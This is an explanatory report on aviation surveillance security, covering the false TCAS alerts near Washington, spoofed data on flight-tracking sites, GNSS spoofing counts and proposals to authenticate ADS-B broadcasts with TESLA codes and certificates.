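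The official account therefore rests on an unpublished analysis that the FAA described to congressional staff. Slides by Longo and colleagues for a February 2026 conference still listed the event as having no official explanation from the FAA. The agency had indeed published no finding, although Rocheleau had confirmed the cause orally. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), released that July, stated that there had been "no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics". The statement appears in the introduction to an audit of how agencies manage cybersecurity, and GAO had not set out to investigate the Washington alerts. In August, *Marine One's Near-Miss Incident Was Scarier Than It Looks* (Wise, 2026) still blamed the Secret Service. It also reported that a congressman had sponsored amendments that would make the Pentagon coordinate better with the FAA before testing systems that could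 affect civilian flights.

### The argument that the signal was deliberate

Longo and colleagues present the morning's alerts as probable evidence that a cyberattack on TCAS has already taken place. They reason that a transmitter spilling into a neighbouring band normally drowns out or damages other signals, whereas TCAS was receiving replies it could read, and nearly all of them were the same. Stray noise would be unlikely to produce replies describing an aircraft at 2,300 feet more than a hundred times over three hours.

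A laboratory test in a shielded enclosure, using a certified instrument for testing transponders, supported the argument. It showed that a transmitter on the ground could make a false aircraft appear right beside an airliner nearly 2 km away. The test established that the explanation is physically possible, but it could not show that anyone had done this on 1 March.

Ryan Gerdes, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, raised a different doubt with Wise. Drones don't usually carry TCAS, so he saw no reason for counter-drone equipment to send signals aimed at it. Longo and colleagues suggest a possible answer, that a security agency might use false traffic to keep piloted aircraft away from a protected area. This is a guess, as the Secret Service has never described the equipment.

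The researchers also estimated the transmitter's position. Their program starts with a thousand possible positions. For each alert, it compares the reported distance and direction with what a transmitter at each position could have produced. It gives more weight to positions that fit and gradually drops those that don't. In simulations of similar cases, half the estimates fell within 855 metres of the true position. When the simulated transmitter was moving, the area of uncertainty grew about thirtyfold, so a small area is some evidence that the transmitter stayed in one place.

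For 1 March, the program had narrowed the source to about 4.3 square kilometres with data from two aircraft, within 40 minutes of the first alert. That area is only a 33% confidence region, so by the program's own estimate there was a two in three chance that the transmitter was outside it. By the same formula, a region with a 95% chance of containing the transmitter would cover about 32 square kilometres.

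With all the alerts included, the best estimate lay 892 metres from the centre of the closed airspace around the Naval Observatory. The slides misreport the paper by giving a 94% probability that the transmitter was inside that zone. In the paper, 94% means that the zone scored almost as well as an area of equal size around the best estimate. Both areas could have a modest chance of containing the transmitter.

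Even so, the estimate, which came from different data, agrees with what the FAA told Congress. The two accounts conflict less than the word "cyberattack" suggests. The equipment may have been built to send false replies, and its operators may not have meant to affect airliners. Cruz himself called the effect inadvertent. Longo and colleagues concede that "detection alone does not constitute attribution" and note that a hostile state could place a transmitter near a sensitive site to throw suspicion on the US government. No public evidence supports this, and the FAA's report that it corrected the source makes it less likely, since a foreign saboteur would probably not have cooperated.

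### The advisory of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, less than six weeks before the alerts, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of this weakness in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. The warning describes two flaws. One allows false aircraft to appear on cockpit displays and possibly to set off commands. The other allows an outsider to switch the commands off on some aircraft. Owners can fully fix the second flaw by installing a newer transponder or moving to ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system. CISA offered no mitigation for the first.

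CISA judged that both flaws needed very specific conditions and were unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory, and it knew of no public case. The FAA had made a similar judgement about spoofing in 2010. By January there was already some reason for doubt. Wise reports that crews landing at New York's JFK airport in December had received commands with no traffic in sight, though he gives no cause.

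A more specific weakness of the advisory was that CISA had assessed the difficulty of an attack that Longo and others demonstrated in 2024, which used the newer Mode S format. The intruder over the Potomac used the older format, and Longo and colleagues found that attack simpler. They briefed CISA before publishing, and the agency was then updating its advisory.

### The old format

TCAS accepts old-style replies because some aircraft can't send anything better, and a collision with one of them would be as deadly as any other. But an old-style reply has no address to check and no spare room for a signature. TCAS also can't coordinate with such an aircraft, so it chooses the manoeuvre alone.

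Even if engineers added authentication to Mode S, an attacker could still fake an aircraft in the old format for as long as TCAS had to accept it. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, and Longo and colleagues cite it as a known objection to cryptographic fixes while old and new equipment are both in use. Regulators could prevent it by banning the old transponders, which owners would have to pay to replace. They could also let old-format replies trigger traffic advisories but not commands to climb or descend, but that would weaken protection against collisions with aircraft that can't coordinate avoidance maneuvers.

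### An innocent cause is hard to establish too

For three hours, neither the pilots nor the controllers could tell whether the cause was a fault, a test or an attack. The FAA needed specialised equipment and staff to find the source, and 26 days passed before anyone publicly explained the alerts. Cruz and the FAA then blamed an agency that denied responsibility. If the replies had carried signatures, TCAS could have rejected the intruder, or at least marked it as unverified, within seconds. The FAA would still have had to search for the transmitter, because a missing signature doesn't identify the sender, but it would have known from the first alert that it was looking for a transmitter rather than an aircraft.

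Longo and colleagues propose a cheaper improvement without keys. Aircraft would broadcast the intruder's distance, direction and height for every alert, including traffic advisories and alerts about intruders with newer transponders, which are now reported only by address. The ADS-B standard has five unused message types that could carry the data. Investigators could locate the source of false signals faster, but crews would still hear the false commands.

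One crew on 1 March ignored its command, and Longo told Wise that this worried him most. The pilots had good visibility and could see that no other aircraft was there. A crew in cloud could not check this way, and if pilots learn from false alerts to trust their own judgement over TCAS, they may ignore a command when the other aircraft is real.

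## A fake presidential aircraft on a tracking site, and real aircraft reporting false positions

The alerts over the Potomac probably came from a transmitter on the ground that imitated an aircraft. False positions can also reach a screen without anyone forging a radio message. An ADS-B message has a sender, which is the aircraft's transponder, and content, which is the position, height and speed. It also has a carrier, which is whatever takes it from the transponder to the reader and may include a hobbyist's receiver, an internet connection and a website's servers. The carrier can deliver a message that no transponder sent, and a real transponder can send a wrong position that arrives unaltered.

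### VANCE1

Early on 28 January 2026, ADS-B Exchange, a public flight-tracking site, showed one of the two Boeing 747s that serve as Air Force One flying over Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in Florida under the call sign VANCE1. *Air Force One J.D. Vance Meme Spoof*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, dates the first post about it to around 1:15 a.m. local time. Over about two hours, the track drew a popular doctored photograph of Vice President JD Vance with fat cheeks and curly hair. The site colours tracks by altitude, so changes in the reported altitude shaded the picture.

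The address was the real aircraft's, but the rest of the data was absurd. It showed a 747 at up to 50,000 feet with a ground speed of about 80 knots, roughly half a 747's landing speed.

In *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance*, a discussion that the user wubin started on the technology forum Hacker News, commenters found no trace of the flight on at least five other tracking sites. Volunteers' receivers typically feed several sites, and that part of Florida has many receivers, so a real radio broadcast should have appeared on those sites too. The commenters inferred that someone had sent invented data over the internet to ADS-B Exchange alone.

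A widely read social media post, which Know Your Meme reproduces, instead blamed false radio signals from the ground. The post doesn't explain why the other sites showed nothing. False signals would also fit the evidence if they reached only one receiver and that receiver fed only this site, but that would require more coincidence.

ADS-B Exchange appears to have published no explanation, although it is best placed to know which account supplied the data. When a second drawing appeared on 29 January, this time using the addresses of both presidential 747s, the site blocked their track histories and sent visitors back to the plain map. Press coverage was thin. Fan (2026) wrote in *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States*, an article on a car website, that someone "likely" injected false data through a ground-based receiver. Certainly no 747 flew the route, and the data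 probably arrived over the internet. Nobody has publicly identified the culprit.

### A jet that landed only on the map

Another case on the same site has lasted longer. On 29 January 2025 the site showed a private jet, registration D-AGLO, landing at Amsterdam between two airliners. In *Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F*, a thread on the site's forum, L10H (2025) reported that a home receiver had recorded both airliners but not the jet. On the tower's radio frequency, a listener could hear both airliners get clearance to land, but no other aircraft get clearance between them. The jet's path closely matched that of an easyJet flight earlier the same day, though its reported speeds were about 40% higher.

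L10H also found that ADS-B Exchange had no record of a real landing by D-AGLO, which the home receiver had logged at Amsterdam on 21 August 2024. L10H suspected that someone was sending false data to hide the jet's flights. One reply objected that an outsider might submit false data but couldn't also block the real data, and another respondent asked the site's engineers to investigate. A year later the false flights were still appearing. According to a February 2026 post in *Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F* (2026), the site showed the jet taking off from Munich while a live camera on the runway showed no such aircraft.

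### How far the proof has to travel

ADS-B Exchange's *Media Kit* describes a network of over 20,000 receivers whose data the site displays "as received". Even if every aircraft signed its broadcasts, a volunteer's receiver could check each signature and then upload only the decoded position. The site would then have to trust the volunteer, and VANCE1 could still have appeared.

To reject VANCE1, the site would need the original signed message and a way to check that the key belonged to the presidential aircraft. The signed message would also need to include the time, so that the site could detect a replay of an old flight. Every system between the aircraft and whoever relies on the message has to pass the signed message on intact, but a tracking site's upload system usually doesn't need to keep more than the position.

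The site could authenticate its volunteers instead. One commenter in wubin's discussion pointed out that uploading already requires an account, which is easy to get. Stricter checks on accounts would make a culprit easier to trace and block, but a volunteer with a verified identity could still upload false data. Fan reports that some newer networks are introducing more secure receivers to reduce the problem.

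The same commenter suggested flagging any odd track that only one receiver reports in an area with many. This check needs no keys and would probably have caught VANCE1. It would work badly in remote regions, where a single receiver may be the only source of genuine reports. Volunteers also often enter the wrong location for their equipment, which would make the check less reliable.

Signatures also can't show what a carrier has left out. A site could display only validly signed messages and still mislead readers by omitting a landing, as ADS-B Exchange did, for whatever reason, with the real D-AGLO.

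VANCE1 did little harm because controllers don't use ADS-B Exchange to separate aircraft. One commenter had heard controllers say on podcasts that colleagues in towers without radar displays sometimes check public trackers informally. Other commenters doubted this, and nobody has measured how common the practice is.

### Real aircraft that broadcast the wrong position

On 9 March 2025, a Qatar Airways Airbus A350 flying near Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic, broadcast positions that showed it flying three quarters of a circle and then straight north. Its satellite navigation receiver had accepted false signals. The aircraft was real, its transponder worked, and nobody tampered with its broadcasts.

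Such a receiver works out its position by timing signals from satellites, usually those of the American GPS. Jamming blocks the signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing supplies false signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position, which ADS-B broadcasts as if it were correct. Engineers call both GNSS (global navigation satellite system) interference.

In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ADS-B itself to find these events. Their software looks for aircraft whose reported positions jump farther than an airliner could have flown in the time between reports. Low speeds are another clue. Aircraft caught by the spoofing around Smolensk, in western Russia, appear to circle at about 200 km/h, while an airliner cruises at about 900 km/h. The reported height can also reveal a false position, because spoofing makes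 the GPS height wrong but doesn't affect an altimeter that measures air pressure.

Lo and colleagues found six spoofing events in Myanmar on 1 March 2025. The smallest affected three aircraft and the largest 37, and the false tracks were mostly circles between 60 and 400 metres across. From the size and speed of the circles, they inferred that the spoofing was meant to confuse small drones and affected the airliners only incidentally. Near the border between India and Pakistan, detections stopped briefly in spring 2025, during fighting between the two countries. Airliners were avoiding the area, so the method had no aircraft to observe, and the gap is little evidence that the spoofing had stopped.

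Authenticating the sender would help little here. The A350's signature would have been valid, and a controller who checked it would have learned that a real Qatar Airways aircraft had sent those positions. That would rule out a phantom and tell the controller that there are passengers somewhere nearby, but not where they are. The forgery happened earlier, when the aircraft received a stranger's unsigned broadcast and accepted it as a satellite signal. A signature could expose it only if the satellites signed their signals and the aircraft checked them.

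The true position has to come from a measurement that doesn't use the message's content. Radar can provide one, as the FAA's plan for combining sources assumes. Multilateration can provide another. Several ground stations record when the same transmission reaches them, and the differences in arrival time show where it was sent from. Lo and colleagues used such data, with estimates where there were gaps, to follow an Embraer jet that lost its position near Kaliningrad, reported a false one, lost that too and finally recovered. The jet had changed course slightly in the meantime, so a straight line between its last good position and its next one would have put it in the wrong place.

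Even a trustworthy ground station can send bad data. American stations also broadcast the positions of aircraft they track by radar to pilots with receivers. According to a commenter in wubin's discussion who had studied the tracks, stations around New York once broadcast targets rotated 13 degrees from the real aircraft, apparently because an FAA system mishandled the difference between true and magnetic north. An FAA signature on those messages would have been valid even though the positions were wrong.

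### Counting the interference

The published figures all show that interference has grown since 2023, but they measure different things. Two come from EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, a news article that cites ICAO and a separate workgroup. Two more come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Aviacionaldia's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), a news summary, reports one, and Careen, an IATA executive, gives the other in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*. The fifth comes from an academic paper, *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* (Romano, Lo and colleagues, 2026).

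| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 36,253, January 2023 to September 2024 | Interference events that ICAO recorded, jamming and spoofing together | EconoTimes |
| 41,000 in one month | Flights spoofed, as a workgroup estimated | EconoTimes |
| Up 193% from 2023 to 2025 | Spoofing incidents in IATA's safety report; jamming rose 67% | Aviacionaldia |
| Up 60% since 2023 | Losses of GPS signal in airlines' flight data | Careen |
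| More events, smaller share of flight time, 2024 to 2025 | Spoofing that Stanford's software detected in ADS-B data | Romano and colleagues |

The first two rows could both be right, even though ICAO's total works out at only about 1,700 events a month, because one event can affect dozens of flights, as in Myanmar, and official counts leave out unreported events. IATA (2026) counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 3.2 million a month, so 41,000 would be a little over 1% of a month's flights.

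Careen's figure probably understates spoofing, because a receiver that accepts false signals may not register any loss. Romano and colleagues suggest that the share of flight time affected fell because spoofing decreased in Israel, even as it spread to new places. A crew on a typical route may therefore have been slightly less likely to encounter spoofing in 2025 than in 2024, but controllers had to expect it in more regions.

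### What it does to crews and controllers

The best official account of the effect on controllers is of an incident that predates the period these figures cover. According to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026, spoofing around Dallas airport in 2022 confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots fell back on ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO also found that the FAA cannot detect such interference as it happens and investigates only after somebody reports it, which officials blamed on the budget.

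Careen stresses that aircraft can still navigate safely without GPS, but losing it adds to the work of crews and controllers. He wants governments to keep ground-based navigation aids until they have robust alternatives. Romano and colleagues' simulations support the general point, though they used a simplified fighter jet to stand in for autonomous aircraft. The simulated aircraft crashed only when they took their heading from the false signals rather than from an independent source.

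### Eight controllers look for attacks

There is little evidence on whether controllers can recognise false ADS-B data on a screen. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) tested eight experienced Swedish controllers at the Malmö control centre, none of whom had any training on cyberattacks. The exercise seems to be the one that SESAR JU, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, dates to 3–7 February 2025.

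Each controller did three 25-minute runs on a simulator. The first was for practice and didn't count. Before the second they had a short briefing on the attacks to expect, and before the third they watched an animated explanation. The six kinds of attack included aircraft that ignored instructions, stood still for a few seconds, reported wrong heights and speeds, or appeared twice with the same identity. Attacks occurred at random, so no two runs were alike.

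A correct report earned 100 points if made within a minute, falling to 50 after five minutes. A wrong report, or no report within eight minutes, lost 100 points. The average score rose from −391 in the second run to −199 in the third, and seven of the eight participants improved, but nobody scored above zero in either run.

The negative scores don't necessarily mean that controllers did badly, because Hagl and colleagues weighted the points by how often controllers detected each kind of attack. If controllers caught one kind 80% of the time, a correct report of it earned at most 20 points and a miss lost 80, so a group that caught four out of five would average zero at best. The weighting alone doesn't explain a score as low as −391. A missed attack can lose no more than 100 points, and the final score is an average per attack, so −391 implies several wrong reports for every real attack,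 unless the description of the scoring is incomplete. The paper doesn't give the number of wrong reports, which would be the most useful figure to have because a controller who dismisses a real aircraft as fake may steer another one into it.

The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group, they can't separate the effect of the animation from that of another 25 minutes' practice. The controllers' confidence in their own judgement rose only slightly, from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 0 to 4, which could be chance with eight people. They were also working in the airspace around Venice, which wasn't their own, and typing instructions instead of speaking to pilots. One participant said that the equipment at work helps to tell a pilot's error from an attack, and the simulator had nothing like it.

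The exercise also taught controllers to treat a strange track as an attack. Near Kaliningrad, however, an aircraft that appears to circle slowly over the wrong city is usually a real airliner whose crew have done nothing wrong, and the controller's first job is to work out its true position.

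## Proposals to add authentication to aircraft broadcasts

Engineers have proposed ways to authenticate ADS-B broadcasts since at least 2006. The most detailed recent design is CABBA, by Ngamboé and colleagues, mainly from Polytechnique Montréal and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Two of them also co-wrote the Internet-Draft by Moskowitz and colleagues, which builds on CABBA and adds practical detail.

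The draft is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an adopted standard, and its front page names no working group. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. Moskowitz and colleagues first posted theirs in March 2026 and had reached version 03 by August. IETF approval wouldn't put the design into aircraft, because RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, write the standards for aircraft radios.

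### What a design has to fit

A digital signature of ordinary strength is 512 bits long, but an ADS-B message has 56 bits for content. One signature would take up ten messages, and an aircraft sends only about six a second.

Sending more messages is not a good solution. Moskowitz and colleagues report that in some parts of the world the 1090 MHz frequency is close to saturation and receivers are losing messages.

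Aircraft also can't all change at once. Ngamboé and colleagues expect that authorities would need at least five to ten years to agree on a standard and make it compulsory, and aircraft with old equipment would keep flying long after that. Old receivers must therefore be able to read messages from newly equipped aircraft. Since airliners cross borders, a receiver in one country must also accept proof issued by another country.

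Ngamboé and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier proposals and found that each failed at least one requirement. Existing receivers cannot read encrypted messages. Codes made with a shared key let any receiver forge messages, and signatures take up too much of the frequency. A 2017 design, the closest predecessor of CABBA, met the security goals but would have increased each aircraft's traffic by about a third.

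### Finding room in the radio signal

Both CABBA and the draft rely on phase overlay, an optional feature that RTCA added to its 1090 MHz standard in December 2020. An ordinary ADS-B message has 112 pulses, each representing a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it comes early or late in its microsecond. A radio wave also has a phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. Older receivers don't need the phase to read the message, so a transmitter can vary it without disturbing them. Using eight different phases adds three bits to each pulse, or 336 bits per message.

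Less than half of that is left for content in the draft:

| Use of the overlay | Bits | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Reference phase, which the receiver needs for comparison | 12 | 324 |
| Error correction | 120 | 204 |
| Message type | 8 | 196 |
| Timestamp | 24 | 172 |
| Authentication code | 28 | 144 |

The timestamp counts the seconds since the last 1 January or 1 July. Receivers need it because satellites and ground stations relay some ADS-B messages, which can then arrive late, twice or in the wrong order.

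The authentication code covers the ordinary message as well as the overlay. The code is 28 bits long, so a random guess has about a 1 in 268 million chance of being correct. Trying every code would fill the whole frequency for about nine hours, but the key changes every five seconds. Ngamboé and colleagues had considered 32 bits the ideal minimum. The draft's shorter code leaves more space for other data, and the difference matters little when keys change so quickly.

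The remaining 144 bits can repeat the content of the previous two messages, at 56 bits each, with 32 bits to spare. This gives a receiver that missed a message a second chance to get it. The space can instead hold the 128-bit key that the authentication method requires.

### Codes made with a key that is still secret

TESLA, which Adrian Perrig and colleagues published in the early 2000s, uses message authentication codes but avoids the weakness of a shared key. The sender makes the codes with a key that nobody else has, and publishes the key once it is too late to forge messages with it.

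Suppose the Fokker 70 with the address 4840D6 used TESLA. Before departure, its transponder divides the flight into intervals of five seconds and makes a key for each one. It picks the last key, K_N, at random and calculates the others backwards:

K_i = F(K_{i+1}), for i = N−1, …, 1, 0

F is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who has K₁₀₀ can therefore work out K₉₉, K₉₈ and so on down to K₀, but not K₁₀₁. A 20-hour flight needs 14,400 keys, which the aircraft uses in the reverse of the order it made them, starting with K₁.

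1. In interval 100, about eight minutes into the flight, the transponder attaches to each message a code that it calculates from the message and K₁₀₀. (Strictly, it uses a second key derived from K₁₀₀, because it is bad practice to use one key for two purposes.)
2. The receiver can't check these codes yet. It stores the messages and marks them as pending.
3. In interval 101, the aircraft broadcasts K₁₀₀ and uses K₁₀₁ for its new messages.
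4. The receiver calculates F(K₁₀₀) and compares the result with K₉₉, which it already has. If they match, the new key comes from the same chain as the old one.
5. It then recalculates the codes of the stored messages with K₁₀₀. If these match too, the messages came from whoever made the chain, and nobody has altered them.

A receiver that missed K₉₉ can apply F twice to K₁₀₀ and compare the result with K₉₈, so a lost key delays the check but doesn't prevent it. A forger can also hear K₁₀₀, but receivers reject any new message that uses it.

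This works only if the receiver knows whether a message arrived before or after the aircraft disclosed the key. Moskowitz and colleagues want the aircraft to wait at least half a second after the interval ends before disclosing the key, so that relayed copies have time to arrive. The clocks of aircraft and receivers have to agree closely enough for that margin to work. The 2017 design took its time from GPS. If new equipment did the same, receivers might reject genuine messages from an aircraft whose GPS unit had the wrong time.

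### Linking the chain to an aircraft

None of these checks establishes who made the chain. Someone else could broadcast their own chain with the Fokker's address. A receiver in range of both would detect two chains using 4840D6 and could sort the messages into two groups, but it couldn't identify which group came from the Fokker. Ngamboé and colleagues call this sorting same-origin discrimination. It would improve on ADS-B today, in which the receiver would combine both sets of messages into one confused track.

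The aircraft proves its identity by signing one of the keys in the chain with its private key. The receiver checks the signature with the public key in the aircraft's certificate. Every later key can be traced back to the signed one, so one signature can be enough for a whole flight.

In the draft, the signed key takes 814 bits, including 512 for the signature itself, and fills the overlays of five messages. The essential parts of the certificate take 1,012 bits and fill six. A receiver needs every piece, and Ngamboé and colleagues estimate that receivers lose about 22% of messages in the wider airspace around an airport. If losses were independent, all five pieces of a signed key would arrive about 29% of the time. Sending one more message, from which the receiver could rebuild any one missing piece, would raise that to about 60%. Moskowitz and colleagues recommend this kind of correction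 but haven't chosen a method.

A ground station with an internet connection can avoid the problem by using the 128-bit tag that the aircraft broadcasts to look up the certificate and the signed key online. Another aircraft usually can't do this, so it must either receive the pieces by radio or already have the certificates on board. Moskowitz and colleagues suggest planning for 55,296 certificates from the issuing authorities, although the multiplication they show gives only 4,608. At the sizes they quote, the larger number would take about 44 megabytes, which is very little for a phone but could be a lot for an old certified avionics unit.

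Moskowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a sender can claim any address until the signature arrives. They think sending the signature once a minute may be often enough.

### Tests on existing receivers

Ngamboé and colleagues tested whether existing equipment could still read messages with an overlay. They sent signals for invented aircraft to a portable receiver that private pilots use with a tablet and to a certified Collins unit of the kind found in business jets and airliners. Both displayed the aircraft correctly.

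The result is encouraging but narrow. Many other receiver models remain untested, and the test didn't measure whether receivers lost more messages than before. The researchers tested only the messages that carry a position and a code. They left out those with keys and certificates because they assumed old receivers would ignore them. In CABBA, some of these last about twice as long as a normal ADS-B message. The draft avoids the issue by putting everything into the overlays of standard-length messages. Collins and Bombardier helped fund the research, which doesn't invalidate it, but a test by other manufacturers would be useful.

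Simulations helped determine the number of phases. With eight, the error rate met the standard's limit of one wrong bit in a million as long as the signal was strong enough. Using 16 phases would have carried more data, but the error rate didn't meet the limit.

The estimate of CABBA's load on the frequency is based on a day of ADS-B traffic recorded by a receiver near Orly airport in Paris in August 2023. ADS-B occupied between 2.4% and 9.8% of the available time, depending on the hour. In the heaviest setting, where every aircraft sends a signed key and a certificate every five seconds, CABBA increased the number of packets by 3.76% on average and 5.76% at most. In the lightest setting, with a certificate every 30 seconds, the average increase was 1.56%.

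Ngamboé and colleagues call the effect negligible, and at Orly it was. But their baseline leaves out the radar and TCAS replies on the same frequency, so they also considered a hypothetical airspace where 40% of the time is already taken, and concluded that CABBA would raise this to less than 43%. They seem to have treated all packets as equally long. The additional ones last about twice as long as ordinary ones, so the worst case would be between 44% and 45%. This is still tolerable, and the draft would take up less additional time, because its overlays use pulses the aircraft already sends.

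### How long the proof takes to arrive

A message reaches the receiver at once, but the receiver can't verify it until a few seconds later. For aircraft close enough to be relevant to TCAS, Ngamboé and colleagues estimate an average wait of about three seconds, compared with the 15 to 35 seconds of warning a crew gets before a possible collision. Near airports, controllers would wait three or four seconds, less than the ten seconds a typical radar takes to update.

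At 100 to 150 nautical miles, where they put the loss rate at 83%, they estimate 14 seconds. But their formula allows for only two lost keys in a row, and at such a high loss rate it gives the first attempt a negative probability of success. With any number of losses allowed, the average wait is

T/2 + T · p / (1 − p)

where T is the interval of five seconds and p the share of messages lost. For p = 0.83 this comes to about 27 seconds. The loss rate itself may be too pessimistic, because it comes from studies that counted a message as lost if any receiver in range missed it. A controller can in any case display a distant aircraft as unconfirmed in the meantime.

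Neither design authenticates the replies that TCAS gets when it interrogates other transponders, so authenticated ADS-B would not have prevented the false alerts over Washington.

### A gradual changeover

Moskowitz and colleagues plan for a long period in which old and new equipment work side by side. Newly equipped aircraft would send the ordinary message and the overlay in the same pulses. An aircraft sends 31 ordinary messages in five seconds. The overlays on 16 of them can repeat the content of all 31, and one more overlay carries the key. The other 14 are free for signed keys, certificates and error correction.

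Ground stations could start checking codes at once and compare the results with the ordinary messages. Once most aircraft in a region had the overlay, the authorities there could decide how to treat the rest. Eventually aircraft might stop sending the ordinary messages, which would reduce congestion on the frequency.

The last step is the hardest to imagine, because an aircraft that sent only overlay messages would disappear from the displays of aircraft that couldn't read them. Until a region stops accepting messages without codes, a forger can leave the code out. Authentication would help controllers early on by letting them confirm the aircraft that have it, but it would reliably expose false aircraft only once nearly every real one had it.

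It is uncertain how much new hardware this requires. Many modern transponders process signals in chips that the manufacturer can reprogram, and Moskowitz and colleagues think a software update might be enough for these. They expect that older equipment, especially in private aircraft, probably has its signal processing fixed in the hardware, so its owners would have to replace it. Few transponders have a secure chip for storing a private key. Some could keep the key in protected memory instead, and a state could put aircraft with these transponders in a separate, less trusted group.

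### A new address for each flight

Authentication alone would make aircraft slightly easier to track, because observers would know that the address was genuine. Moskowitz and colleagues therefore add an option for aircraft to use a random 24-bit address on each flight. The certificate for that flight links the address to a public key. Anyone can check that an authority has approved the aircraft, but only authorised organisations can identify it. The FAA already has a programme that gives private aircraft alternative addresses, though not a new one for each flight.

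Changing an aircraft's address would respond to private pilots' complaint in 2007 that anyone could look it up. But the 128-bit tag would have to change too, or trackers would follow the tag instead. Someone who saw the aircraft take off could also match it to its new address. Transmitters would get their certificates when the crew filed a flight plan, so the option suits airliners and business jets better than private pilots who fly by sight without filing one.

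### Signatures that quantum computers could not forge

A large quantum computer could break the signatures in both designs. The TESLA codes would be much safer, because they don't use public keys, but without reliable signatures nobody could be sure whose codes they were. NIST has approved signature methods that should resist such computers, but Moskowitz and colleagues find that none is small enough to send over ADS-B.

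Even a compact signature scheme that NIST is still considering, with a 165-byte signature and a 2,230-byte public key, would add about 2,300 bytes to the certificate data. The data would then need roughly 100 messages, and an aircraft would have to devote all its overlays to sending it for 16 seconds.

One compromise is to give the aircraft an ordinary key for each flight, which a forger could not use the next day, and have the issuing authority sign it with the new method. Another version of the same candidate has a signature only 42 bytes longer than today's. Its public key is nearly ten kilobytes, but receivers could store the authorities' keys in advance. Ground stations could download signatures of any size. The draft has no solution for signatures on the aircraft's own keys, which other aircraft must check in the air.

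### Drones, a later broadcast with the same gap

In 2021 the FAA issued a remote identification rule that requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and their pilot's position. They use a short-range signal that ordinary phones can receive, so that a police officer can find out whose drone is overhead. The rule does not require drones to sign these broadcasts. The FAA had also required ADS-B without authentication, and researchers had shown at a hacker conference nine years before the drone rule how easily ADS-B could be imitated.

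The IETF has since published standards, called DRIP (Drone Remote Identification Protocol), that could fill the gap. RFC 9374 (2023) defines the 128-bit tag that the ADS-B draft borrows. The tag identifies the registry that issued it and includes a short fingerprint of the drone's public key, so an impostor can copy the tag but can't produce signatures that match it. RFC 9575 (2024) specifies how a drone sends signatures with its broadcasts. The drone can sign a list of fingerprints of its recent messages, so one signature covers many of them.

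DRIP has the official status that the ADS-B draft lacks, and three of the five people who wrote that draft also helped write DRIP. Its problem was easier, because drones broadcast over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and don't have to share a frequency with air traffic control. But even though drone broadcasts were new, the FAA's rule doesn't require DRIP, and a drone that broadcasts without a signature can still comply.

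### Who would have to agree

RTCA and EUROCAE would have to include authentication in their standards and assign the new message types. National regulators would then have to require it, and each state would need to run an authority that issues certificates and withdraws them when an aircraft is sold or a key is stolen. ICAO would be the natural place to agree on whose certificates to accept. In March 2026 it published a common policy for aviation certificates, which the draft largely follows.

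Ngamboé and colleagues think an international certificate system is achievable fairly soon. They point to ICAO's directory of the keys that countries use to sign electronic passports, in which 90 countries take part. But in the same paper they reject some earlier proposals partly because such a system is "impractical in the current state of global coordination", although CABBA depends on the same kind of certificates. The passport directory shows that states can share keys, but it isn't used to keep aircraft apart, and a traveller whose passport fails an electronic check can wait for an officer to look at it.

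Owners would pay for the equipment, and governments and air traffic services would pay for the certificates and ground stations. Neither paper estimates these costs. Ngamboé and colleagues say only that updating software would cost less than replacing whole units.

### What it takes to change a fleet twice

A current dispute in the United States over receivers for these broadcasts gives some idea of the cost and delay involved. In 2010 the FAA chose not to require aircraft to carry receivers, partly because it could not work out what they would cost, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had recommended them since 2008.

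The Washington collision of January 2025 revived the idea. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require receivers. The House voted 264 to 133 in favor, according to The Lobby News' *ROTOR Act*, a page that tracks the bill, but the procedure required two thirds, which one changed vote would have secured. Opponents had objected to the cost and called ADS-B an "emerging technology", according to AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*.

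In April 2026 the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. It included a ban on airports using ADS-B data to charge landing fees. Airports strongly opposed the ban, according to *House Passes ALERT Act with PAPA Provisions* (2026), a notice from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE). Private pilots had feared such fees since the FAA drafted its original rule.

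The two chambers then negotiated for months, mainly about military aircraft. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported an agreement in principle on 17 November that left the military provisions open. The final deal, reached on 7 December, would require aircraft that must already broadcast to carry working receivers by 31 December 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). It would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting, which would no longer cover routine and training flights, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the deal.

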